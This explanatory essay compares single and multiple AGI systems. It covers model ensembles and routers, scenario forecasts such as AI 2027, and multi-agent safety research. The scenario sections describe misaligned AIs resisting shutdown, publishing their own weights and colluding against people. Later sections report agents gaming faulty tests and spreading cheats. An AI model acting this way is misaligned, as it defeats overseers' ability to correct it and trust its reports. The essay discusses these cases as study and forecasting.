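The strength of the models in a team mattered more than their variety. Debating teams of three strong models averaged 93.7 per cent, teams of three medium-strength models 87.0, and teams of three weak models 75.6. The strongest evidence for mixing came from the weaker teams, which beat their own best member by at least ten points in 19 cases, all on knowledge questions. In those cases, votes among the same models gained even more, averaging 16.4 points. But taking nine answers from a single model also raised average scores by seven or eight points on two knowledge tests, so repetition probably explains much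 of the gain.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault in their early runs that could affect other debate experiments. The transcripts grew too long for some models to process, and those models returned blank answers, which counted as wrong. With more room for the transcript, one model's score on a science test rose from 24 to 82 per cent.

Combining models that make less similar mistakes may not improve a vote much. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined a Llama model with a Qwen model, the correlation between the models' correctness fell by 0.175, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

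### Different models in different roles

Mixed teams have done best when each model has its own job. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one model plan each task and another carry out the plan. They tried all 16 combinations of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1 on five kinds of work.

They compared each mixed team with a blend of the two corresponding same-model teams at the same cost. For example, if one same-model team scores 60 per cent at $1 a task and the other scores 80 per cent at $3, a mixed team that costs $2 a task has to score above 70 per cent.

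On software repairs, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax scored 44 points above the pair's blend. With the roles reversed, the same pair scored 8 points below its blend. Claude planning for GLM scored 36 points below its blend. Mixing models made almost no difference on questions about financial documents, where the four models had similar scores.

Twelve mixed pairings on five kinds of work give 60 results, and the largest is probably partly due to luck. A mixed team can also beat the blend without beating the better same-model team. In the example, a mixed team that scored 75 per cent would beat the blend but still be below 80.

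Another test compared mixed teams with same-model teams on tasks that required a range of software tools. One model planned, another checked the plan, and a third carried it out.

| Planner | Checker | Executor | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 83.8% | $0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.3% | $0.050 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 72.4% | $0.029 |
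| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 71.6% | $0.075 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 68.7% | $0.126 |

The best mixed team beat all three same-model teams by more than 11 points and cost less than two of them. This is good evidence that the models had different strengths, although Jiang, Cheng and colleagues chose MiniMax as the executor because it had already done best in that role on the same benchmark.

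Dividing the work can also help when every agent is the same. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Most teams used only one model, and all configurations had the same amount of computing. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, because separate agents could research company filings, news and operations at the same time.

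In a planning game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the worst kind cut the success rate from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. A single agent could craft an item in three steps, while a team might assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check supplies that all of them could already see. Over all the tests, using a team made almost no difference on average. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) similarly reports that a team with specialised roles was only 1.5 percentage points ahead of a single agent that made the same number of model calls, a difference well within chance.

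### Whether the gain shrinks as the best model improves

Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. On software repairs, where single agents averaged 52.2 per cent, all four kinds of team did slightly or moderately worse. The threshold is rough because the formula behind it explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results not used to fit it. It also comes mainly from teams whose agents all use the same model, and so have no differences in strength to exploit.

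Voting has no such threshold. If their errors were independent, three systems that are each right 95 per cent of the time would be right 99.3 per cent of the time by majority vote. The gain of 4.3 percentage points is smaller than the 9.6 points for systems that are each right 80 per cent of the time, but the vote removes a larger share of the mistakes, about six-sevenths compared with about half.

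The studies of correlated errors found that, in practice, better models tend to make more similar mistakes, which reduces the benefit of combining them. The best model may also become much more accurate than the others. If one system is right 95 per cent of the time and two others are right 80 per cent of the time, an equal-weight majority vote with independent errors is right 94.4 per cent of the time, so the best system would do better alone. Whether combining models helps therefore depends less on how good the best one is than on how close the others are to it.

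Weaker models do not always lower a team's score, though. When Kim, Gu and colleagues had strong and weak models from the same company debate web-research questions, the mixed teams scored 53 per cent with OpenAI's models, compared with 50 for teams of strong models only. The corresponding scores were 47 and 37 with Anthropic's models, and 42 and 43 with Google's.

The tests of planners and executors used models from April 2026 or earlier, and the voting studies used much smaller ones. It is unclear whether mixing would still help the leading models of late 2026.

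### How well routers and orchestrators choose

A router can use a model's strengths without letting weaker models make the answer worse, if it can identify those strengths. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods on 33 models and 21 sets of questions. Different models led in mathematics, programming and logic, as the forecast of different strengths would predict. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores for the benchmark's accuracy-only part, which used 20 small models.

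| Which model answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random one | 48.8 |
| The best single model, every time | 68.0 |
| The one chosen by the best router | 71.9 |
| The best one for each set of questions, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 |
| One that is right, whenever there is one | 91.6 |

Choosing the best model for each set of questions added about five points, and the best router gained nearly four. The much larger gap between 73.1 and 91.6 comes from individual questions that some models got right and others got wrong. Part of that gap is luck. If 20 models all guess on a question with four options, at least one will be right 99.7 per cent of the time, but no router could predict which one.

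Real differences between models on single questions are also hard for routers, which pick a model for each question, to use. When no more than three of the models had the right answer, two leading routers chose one of those models only about a quarter of the time. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods and found that all reached a similar ceiling. More training data and larger networks raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Routers might do better if they could use the models' first steps on a task to choose between them.

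Among 13 larger models, several routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did no better than the best single model.

An orchestrator can change its choice of model as results come in. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two orchestrators that the company trained to manage other companies' frontier models. Fugu picks one model for each request, while Fugu-Ultra plans a sequence of steps for several models. To train Fugu, the company first ran every available model repeatedly on problems with known answers, so that Fugu could learn which was most likely to succeed. The company then trained Fugu on whole programming jobs, because some models were good at making plans but unreliable at editing files or using tools.

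Sakana AI reports that its orchestrators beat the frontier models publicly available at the time and came close to two that weren't public, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. The scores for the competing models come from their developers, and a plan that uses several models costs more than a single call, so the comparison doesn't show that combining models works better than spending the same amount on the best one.

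The company also suggests that orchestration could spread the benefits of AI beyond the few developers that can afford the largest training runs. But Fugu had no access to Fable 5 or Mythos Preview. An orchestrator built on other companies' models stays near the frontier only as long as those companies sell access to their best ones.

Orchestrators also need accurate information about the models they direct. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, a 2025 paper on a small trained orchestrator, also tested GPT-5 and Gemini as orchestrators without special training, each directing a team of three models. Both did better on many tasks this way than alone. But they relied on prior assumptions about which models were good, and did not detect that Claude was weaker on one programming test and GPT-5 on another.

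### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that a patchwork AGI, made up of a network of agents, may arrive before any single system is general. The agents have different skills and tools and can pass tasks to whichever of them is best suited. If no agent can do a task alone, they can split it into parts or work on it together.

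In one example, four AI agents together can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A takes the request and has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A writes the summary.

The agents in this example differ mainly in their tools. A single agent with search, document-reading and coding tools could probably do the whole job, so the division of labour doesn't require models with different strengths. The financial teams that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested did much better than single agents, even though most teams used only one model.

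Tomašev and colleagues expect specialisation mainly for economic reasons. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if frontier models become much cheaper, specialists may still cost slightly less. Demand would then support many specialised agents, and progress would come increasingly from coordinating them better.

This argument also depends on the cost of using a specialist. Suppose a general model costs $1.00 for a task and a specialist costs $0.20, but finding the specialist, briefing it and checking its work adds $0.30. The specialist is still cheaper, at $0.50 in total. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. If both models' prices fell fourfold and the extra $0.30 stayed the same, the general model would be cheaper after a year,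 at $0.25 compared with $0.35 for the specialist.

Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse if these extra costs keep agents expensive to use, and to grow quickly if shared standards make using them nearly free. Two such standards already exist: the Model Context Protocol, which lets agents use tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets them communicate with each other.

A patchwork AGI could develop gradually as agents gained skills, or suddenly when someone introduced a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator if agents could find one another and buy the skills they lacked. The network could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the people did only narrow tasks and the AI agents set the goals.

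Such a system would be hard to recognise, because there is no single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose asking whether the network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also look for clusters of agents that stay closely connected over time.

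The experiments on voting suggest a stricter version of this test, in which each member gets the same computing power and tools as the whole network. Otherwise, the network may beat each member's single attempt just by making more attempts, which wouldn't show that the ability belongs to the group.

Agents with complementary knowledge also don't automatically combine it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model evidence about four candidates. Some of the evidence went to every copy and pointed to the wrong candidate. The rest was divided among them and pointed to the right one. After debating, the copies chose correctly 18 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. One copy with all the evidence was right 92.5 per cent of the time. The agents rarely passed on everything they knew, and most had named the wrong candidate in the first round. Stronger models may communicate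 better, but the result shows that a network can fail even when its agents together have all the necessary information.

### From a network of AGIs to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI and recursive self-improvement. The routes could operate at the same time.

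The main appeal of this route is the number of AI instances that developers could run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more investment and more efficient software together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, developers could run ten billion instances for every one they can run today. Even if each instance were as capable as a person, the collective could be far larger than any human organisation.

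The collective could be smaller or less useful for several reasons. More advanced models may need much more computing. If each instance needed a thousand times as much, there would be ten million instances instead of ten billion. Developers may also use much of the new computing for research instead of running agents, and work that still requires people could delay everything else.

Coordination may become a bottleneck as well. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent used about 7 steps, and their formula predicts 69 for six agents and 157 for ten. The formula is based on teams of at most four agents, so it is a poor guide to teams of millions. Tomašev and colleagues are more optimistic, because AI agents can exchange information much faster than people and one coordinator could deal with every agent without layers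 of managers.

The forecast of several AGI systems with different strengths differs from both patchwork AGI and the collective route to superintelligence. If the connections in a patchwork AGI failed, the general ability would disappear and only specialists would remain, whereas each system in the forecast would still be an AGI on its own. A collective on the route to superintelligence could consist of such AGIs, but it could also consist of a billion copies of one system with a single owner.

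A patchwork AGI might also come first, and individual AGIs might replace it later if some of its systems learned to do every job in the network.

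## Written scenarios with one leading system and with several

A scenario writer has to settle details that a formal model can leave out, such as who leads, how many months behind the rivals are, whether governments step in, and what the AI systems' own goals are. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published one scenario with a clear leader and another with a close race.

### AI 2027 and its single leader

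*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models mainly to do AI research, and each model speeds up work on the next. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and short of chips. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-2, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind.

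Research keeps getting faster, however, so a lead of the same length becomes worth more.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's research speed compared with people alone | Human research equal to a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | 3 months |
| January 2027 | 3 times | 6 months |
| June 2027 | 10 times | 20 months |
| August 2027 | 25 times | 50 months |

The last column assumes that OpenBrain works at the same speed in both months. In August, DeepCent's research runs at only 10 times human speed, mainly because it has half as much computing power as OpenBrain. OpenBrain's American competitors are further behind. In July they release systems close to what OpenBrain had in January and ask for regulation to slow the leader, but the President supports OpenBrain.

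That autumn, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The online edition, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, splits into two endings at this point.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. DeepCent falls three months behind, but its AI, also misaligned, becomes superhuman in early 2028. The two AIs agree to support each other against people. In 2029 they persuade both governments to replace both AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. It supposedly serves America and China, but it actually serves the two AIs' goals and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

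In the slowdown ending, the vote goes the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds more transparent but less capable models, so it loses its lead. The President then closes the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 it is ahead again, with its research running at 200 times human speed and DeepCent's at 150. That July the Chinese AI secretly offers a deal to OpenBrain's system, Safer-4, which is aligned. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space, the Chinese AI gets the rest, and another Consensus-1 enforces the agreement.

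OpenBrain's AI doesn't defeat its rival in either ending. The rival is a few months behind and has a fraction of the leader's chips, but it is still dangerous enough to be worth offering concessions to. So even this single-leader story lacks the last step of the competing forecast, in which the leader uses a decisive strategic advantage to settle the future alone.

### What the authors have revised

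The five authors assumed that OpenBrain would lead, but they no longer think this is the most likely outcome. Eli Lifland, one of the five, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *50* (2026) that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began writing in early 2024, so they assumed that one company would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the number of leaders would have meant rewriting the whole story. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. He adds that they could have foreseen it if they had guessed that computing power would be spread among several companies, because OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using more of it.

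The forecast dates have moved in both directions. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later. According to Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication and later moved to 2030. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

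The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortens the forecasts slightly again. It estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The update also judges the scenario's six-month Chinese lag to be about right, though Beijing has not merged its AI companies' efforts as predicted.

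Bostrom's comparison of leads with takeoffs depends more on how long the takeoff lasts than on when it happens. In *AI 2027*, nine months pass between an AI that can replace the best programmers and superintelligence. Lifland's median estimate for a similar interval is two years, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that it will take ten or more. A two-month lead is 22 per cent of a nine-month takeoff but 8 per cent of a two-year one.

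### A scenario with two rivals one month behind

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the 2027 dates but puts two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind OpenBrain. Steven Veld wrote it with help from Lifland and Kokotajlo.

Under commercial pressure, the companies release powerful models by early summer. NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from hospital software, despite recognising the danger of overdoses, and four patients die. Congress requires companies to hand over their best models for security tests. NeuroMorph more than doubles the share of its computing power it uses for safety, and Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which is mostly aligned.

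OpenBrain nevertheless pulls further ahead, and in September it completes Agent-4, which is misaligned and expects to be caught. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and in China the copy allies with DeepCent's misaligned model. When a leaked memo exposes Agent-4, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris. The government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other, then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and sells most of the company's computing power to Elaris.

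Agent-4 survives by publishing its weights and offering its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen countries start using it. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre, Russia and China threaten nuclear war, and the three AIs negotiate. The Chinese system, now called Deep-2, gets half of space and Agent-4 gets a quarter. Elara-3 gets the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies, along with control of Earth. Another system called Consensus-1 enforces the deal.

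Agent-4 and Deep-2 receive three-quarters of space between them, even though they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. Elara-3 gives up so much because it wants to prevent deaths and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything, while the other two are more willing to gamble. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, by contrast, the stronger side gets most of the resources.

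### Which results come from the smaller lead

Veld changed two main assumptions at once, making the rivals closer and having Agent-4 fight back when people try to shut it down. The two stories in which OpenBrain loses faith in Agent-4 therefore cover only two of the four possible combinations of these assumptions.

| | Agent-4 accepts shutdown | Agent-4 resists |
|---|---|---|
| American rivals at least three months behind | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | No scenario |
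| American rivals one month behind | No scenario | Veld's scenario |

Without the other two, nobody can cleanly separate the effects. Veld's commentary and the plot still allow a rough division.

The smaller lead explains the early releases, which cause the hospital deaths. Those deaths make the public and government take the later warning seriously. The smaller lead also gives the United States a good alternative when it shuts Agent-4 down. Agent-4's resistance explains the second theft, the alliance with the Chinese AI, the spread to other countries and the need for a three-way deal.

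Other results depend on Veld's smaller changes, which made alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and AI persuasion more important. He says that Elara-3 turns out well partly because more companies means more chances of success, and partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. If three companies each independently had a 30 per cent chance of building an aligned system, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 66 per cent. But an optimist who gave a single company a 66 per cent chance would get the same result without any rivals.

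The American companies do not stay level either, although the gap between them is only one month. OpenBrain's lead grows until the government intervenes, and by November Elaris has most of all three companies' computing power. Lifland expects such pressures to favour one winner even in a close race. A government might trust and use only one company's AI. The company with the best AI can also get more out of each chip. If an hour on a chip earns the leader $3 and a follower $1, the leader can rent the follower's chip for $2 an hour and both will be better off, but the follower can no longer use it for its own research.

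These pressures are plausible, but the scenario doesn't test them, because its authors decided what the government would do. A President who feared giving one company too much power could have kept Elaris and NeuroMorph separate.

### Five futures sorted by speed and centralisation

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, varies its assumptions more systematically. It sorts five scenarios by whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or gradually, and by whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

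In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data, and progress shifts towards small models adapted to particular languages and jobs. In one ending, a company called FrontierAI makes a breakthrough, but rivals hire away its researchers, and an open-weight developer catches up four months later. In "Big AI", a few companies gain control of the market with capable agents that still need human supervision, and restrictions on open models and the cost of computing keep competitors out. These companies could dominate everyone else without any one of them dominating the others, so the scenario doesn't fit well into a choice between one actor and several.

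To build the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which gave 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into types.

One of the nine is whether there is a "clear front-runner", meaning a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead, so the answer for *AI 2027* would be no, the same as for Veld's scenario. The leads measured among real developers since 2024 are also too short to qualify. A one-year threshold makes sense if AI improves gradually, but in a fast takeoff a shorter lead could decide the outcome.

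The rules for discarding worlds also contain assumptions. Unless there is an international agreement, the team excludes any world with a clear front-runner where the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. That is reasonable if the front-runner is American, since it would have to be a year ahead of everyone. But read literally, the rule also excludes worlds where a Chinese developer is a year ahead of the Americans.

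### How several systems could end as one

All three endings from the AI Futures Project begin with rival AIs and finish with one system that enforces an agreement between them. In such an agreement, the AIs might divide resources and stay separate, form a coalition, or build a joint successor. Agent-4 and the Chinese model form a coalition when they mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout DeepCent's operations.

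A box in the race ending by the AI Futures Project explains how parties that don't trust each other could build a joint successor. The rivals design a new AI whose overriding goal is to carry out their treaty. They then replace their old systems with it in step, each checking the other's progress. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight all of its opponent's infrastructure as well as the 30 per cent of its own that already runs the new AI. Breaking the deal therefore gets riskier as the replacement continues.

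In the slowdown ending, the AI Futures Project adds chips that can run only the new AI. Neither side has to find every old chip, because once most chips in both countries run the new AI, anyone who wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war at home.

This is one answer to the problem of trust in the lag-attack-defence model, where a follower cannot rely on the leader to keep a promise. But it requires several conditions to hold at once:

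- The designers must be able to give an AI a chosen goal and know that they have succeeded.
- Each side must be able to verify that the other is really replacing its systems.
- Their goals must leave something to trade. Deep-2 and Agent-4 can let Elara-3 have Earth because they care little about it.
- Neither side can be confident of winning alone before the replacement is finished.

The period before the new chips are ready is especially dangerous because a secret project could use it to get ahead. In Veld's scenario, this period lasts nearly a year, during which governments shut down about 90 per cent of AI computing and try to keep hidden computing below 5 per cent of the total. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats fail to agree on a similar system of checks because neither country fully trusts the technology or wants to appear weak.

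A joint design also gives each partner a chance to cheat. World leaders in Veld's scenario accept Consensus-1 because they are not clever enough to see that it serves the AIs' secret deal. A weaker AI that helped a much stronger one design their successor could make the same mistake. Joint successors therefore seem more plausible between systems of similar ability. They also seem more plausible between two or three systems than between ten, which would have 45 pairs to satisfy.

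Systems might also coexist without merging. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, describes Guive Assadi's argument that AIs would respect the property of weaker parties because each would expect stronger AIs to overtake it eventually. Lifland objects that intelligence has limits, so no successor could overtake an AI that had reached them. Filan replies that reaching those limits might take a very long time.

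Governments could also try to keep several developers in business. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the group wants to happen rather than what it expects. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, America and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan as involving "multiple companies across multiple countries". The companies remain separate only as long as the deal holds.

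Whether merged AIs count as one system depends on what happens to the originals. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, Consensus-1 replaces them and has no rival. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 continue to exist and pursue different goals in their own parts of space, while Consensus-1 enforces the borders. This arrangement would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though it contains three superintelligent systems.

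### Plausible stories and their chances

A consistent story can still be very unlikely, because each further step that has to come true lowers the probability of the whole. The four conditions for the rival forecast are an example. Lifland accepts this trade-off between detail and probability, and recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in *AI 2027*.

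Choosing the most likely event at every step causes a different problem, because it leaves out surprises that are rare in any one month but common over several years. Suppose a leading company has a 10 per cent chance of losing its lead each month. A writer who always picked the more likely outcome would keep that company ahead for the whole story, although its chance of staying ahead for a year is only 28 per cent. Lifland says the team tried to avoid making events too normal, but probably should have included more upheaval.

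The number of scenarios with a given ending doesn't show how probable that ending is either. The Centre for Future Generations left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because they mattered less for policy, but said these worlds were not unlikely. The three Consensus-1 endings are not independent evidence for mergers, since Veld took the idea from *AI 2027*. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether those problems reflect something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

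Writing a scenario in detail helps reveal assumptions that an abstract argument hides. Veld's story led Kokotajlo to admit that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the slowdown ending. He also finds Veld's sequence of crises and treaties a little too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed. He still takes the story seriously because similar events often occur in the role-playing exercises his team runs.

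Different strengths play only a small part in any of these futures. In Veld's scenario, Elaris starts with the most reliable personal assistant, NeuroMorph with the best AI programmer and OpenBrain with the best AI researcher. OpenBrain's strength immediately speeds up its own work and puts it a month ahead, much as system B in the toy table could use its programming skill to improve at everything else. After that, the AIs differ mainly in overall ability, goals and willingness to break rules, though Agent-4 keeps an advantage in hacking. *AI 2027* describes how its first research model's abilities differ from people's, but not how rival models' abilities differ from one another. None of the Centre's nine factors covers differences in strengths, and "Plateau" has specialised models but no general intelligence.

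## Whether several systems would be safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose lag-attack-defence model concerns how many AGIs survive, also tentatively argue that people would be safer with many surviving AGIs than with one. Suppose each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If many AGIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can act on people's behalf.

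The argument assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others', and that an aligned minority can protect people. The table shows the chance that people are safe if there are ten AGIs, each with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

| Aligned systems needed to protect people | If alignment is independent | If all ten are aligned or none is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
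| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |

If each AGI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, a single system gives people a 10 per cent chance of being safe. Ten systems are much safer than one if people need only one or two aligned allies, and more dangerous if they need three or more. In a very large population of systems, the aligned share will be close to a tenth, so people are almost certainly safe if a tenth is enough and almost certainly unsafe if they need a fifth.

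Better alignment methods do not always favour several systems either. If each AGI independently has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, a single system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. But if there are ten, and any misaligned one could cause a catastrophe that the others couldn't stop, all ten must be aligned, and the chance of that is only 35 per cent. How many aligned AGIs people need depends mostly on whether defence can keep up with attack. Societies survive some violent criminals because everyone else can usually contain them, but that would not be true if each criminal could release an unstoppable plague.

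Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people would need a "critical mass" of aligned systems, but don't say how large it would have to be. They add that people might keep some influence even if most AGIs were misaligned, as small states do by joining coalitions. But small states have votes, territory and trade to offer. People would have similar bargaining power while they still owned the data centres and controlled the courts, but perhaps not for long afterwards.

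### Whether systems would go wrong independently

AI systems have a lot in common even before they are deployed. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that the largest models have overlapping training data and that many products run on the same underlying model. Leading models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes on exam questions, though a shared wrong answer is only weak evidence of shared values.

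Copies of one model can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents began building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity all repeatedly asked it to run their jobs. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Together they nearly brought the system to a standstill, whereas a single agent doing this would have been a nuisance.

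Agents can also become more alike by watching one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code that targeted the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

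Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' previous submissions, which an automatic check had marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, the code stayed in the record, and 34 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled work from six others, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The cheating did not always persist. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

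Vaid also tested whether honest agents could stop cheating from spreading, which bears on how much an aligned minority could do. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But warnings were much less effective once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, after which 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

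The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and six frontier models, but 16,129 of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, so some may have copied it because it worked rather than because the team seemed to approve.

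The main exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests that systems from different companies could fail more independently than copies of one system. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a model that resists copying cheats in one setting may not do so in another. None of Vaid's experiments put live agents from different companies on the same team, which would be the closest test of a world with several AGIs.

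Even copies of one model sometimes split into opposing groups. In a Google DeepMind case study reported by tbreak, 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One copy found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread to all the problems still open. Other copies audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints unprompted, but according to Vaid, they had no tools to stop the cheating. An aligned minority may therefore need both good values and the power to block others.

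Similar behaviour has occurred outside controlled experiments. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a cyberattack in which some AI agents justified continuing on the grounds that their peers were already taking part. He cautions that the agents probably found one another only because they were already looking for ways to cheat on a task. If so, the group may have made bad behaviour worse without turning well-behaved agents into bad ones.

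### Second chances and rivals that block each other

The thought experiment leaves out that developers can learn from the first systems, which is one of the best reasons to want several. If a misaligned AGI is only one of several, its developers and their competitors can study what went wrong, whereas nobody can correct the mistake if it gains a decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose the first AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, and developers learn enough from each failure to raise the next one's chance by 10 percentage points. The chance that at least one of the first five is aligned is then 85 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if nobody learns anything. Developers can learn this way only if the early failures are visible and survivable. They would not learn in time from a misaligned system that behaved well until it had enough power.

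Rival systems might also protect people without meaning to. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* argues that one misaligned AI might stop another from wiping out humanity if it expected its rival to gain more from the extinction. This could happen, but people would be relying on a disagreement between systems that did not care about them. The protection would end if the systems struck a deal or merged, as they do in the AI Futures Project's scenarios.

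A single system could be dangerous even if it did exactly what its owner wanted. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that whoever controls it could permanently lock in their own values, and that so much power in one organisation would attract ruthless people to the top. One organisation would probably also test its system less thoroughly than an industry of competitors and outside researchers would. Rival states might attack first if they thought one project was about to take control of the world.

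These are strong objections to a single system owned by a company or government, and the 10 per cent figure does not reflect them. In the thought experiment, a system is aligned only if it shares humanity's values, so a system that simply obeyed a dictator would not qualify.

### Competition, conflict and collusion

Having several systems creates dangers of its own, some of which arise even when every system is aligned with its owner. Hammond and colleagues sort failures among groups of AI agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but choose incompatible ways of getting it. In conflict, agents with different goals end up worse off than they could have been. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete.

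Hammond and colleagues give an example of how different skills can cause miscoordination. They trained one language model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which require drivers to pull over to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were much weaker than today's, and the researchers expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating.

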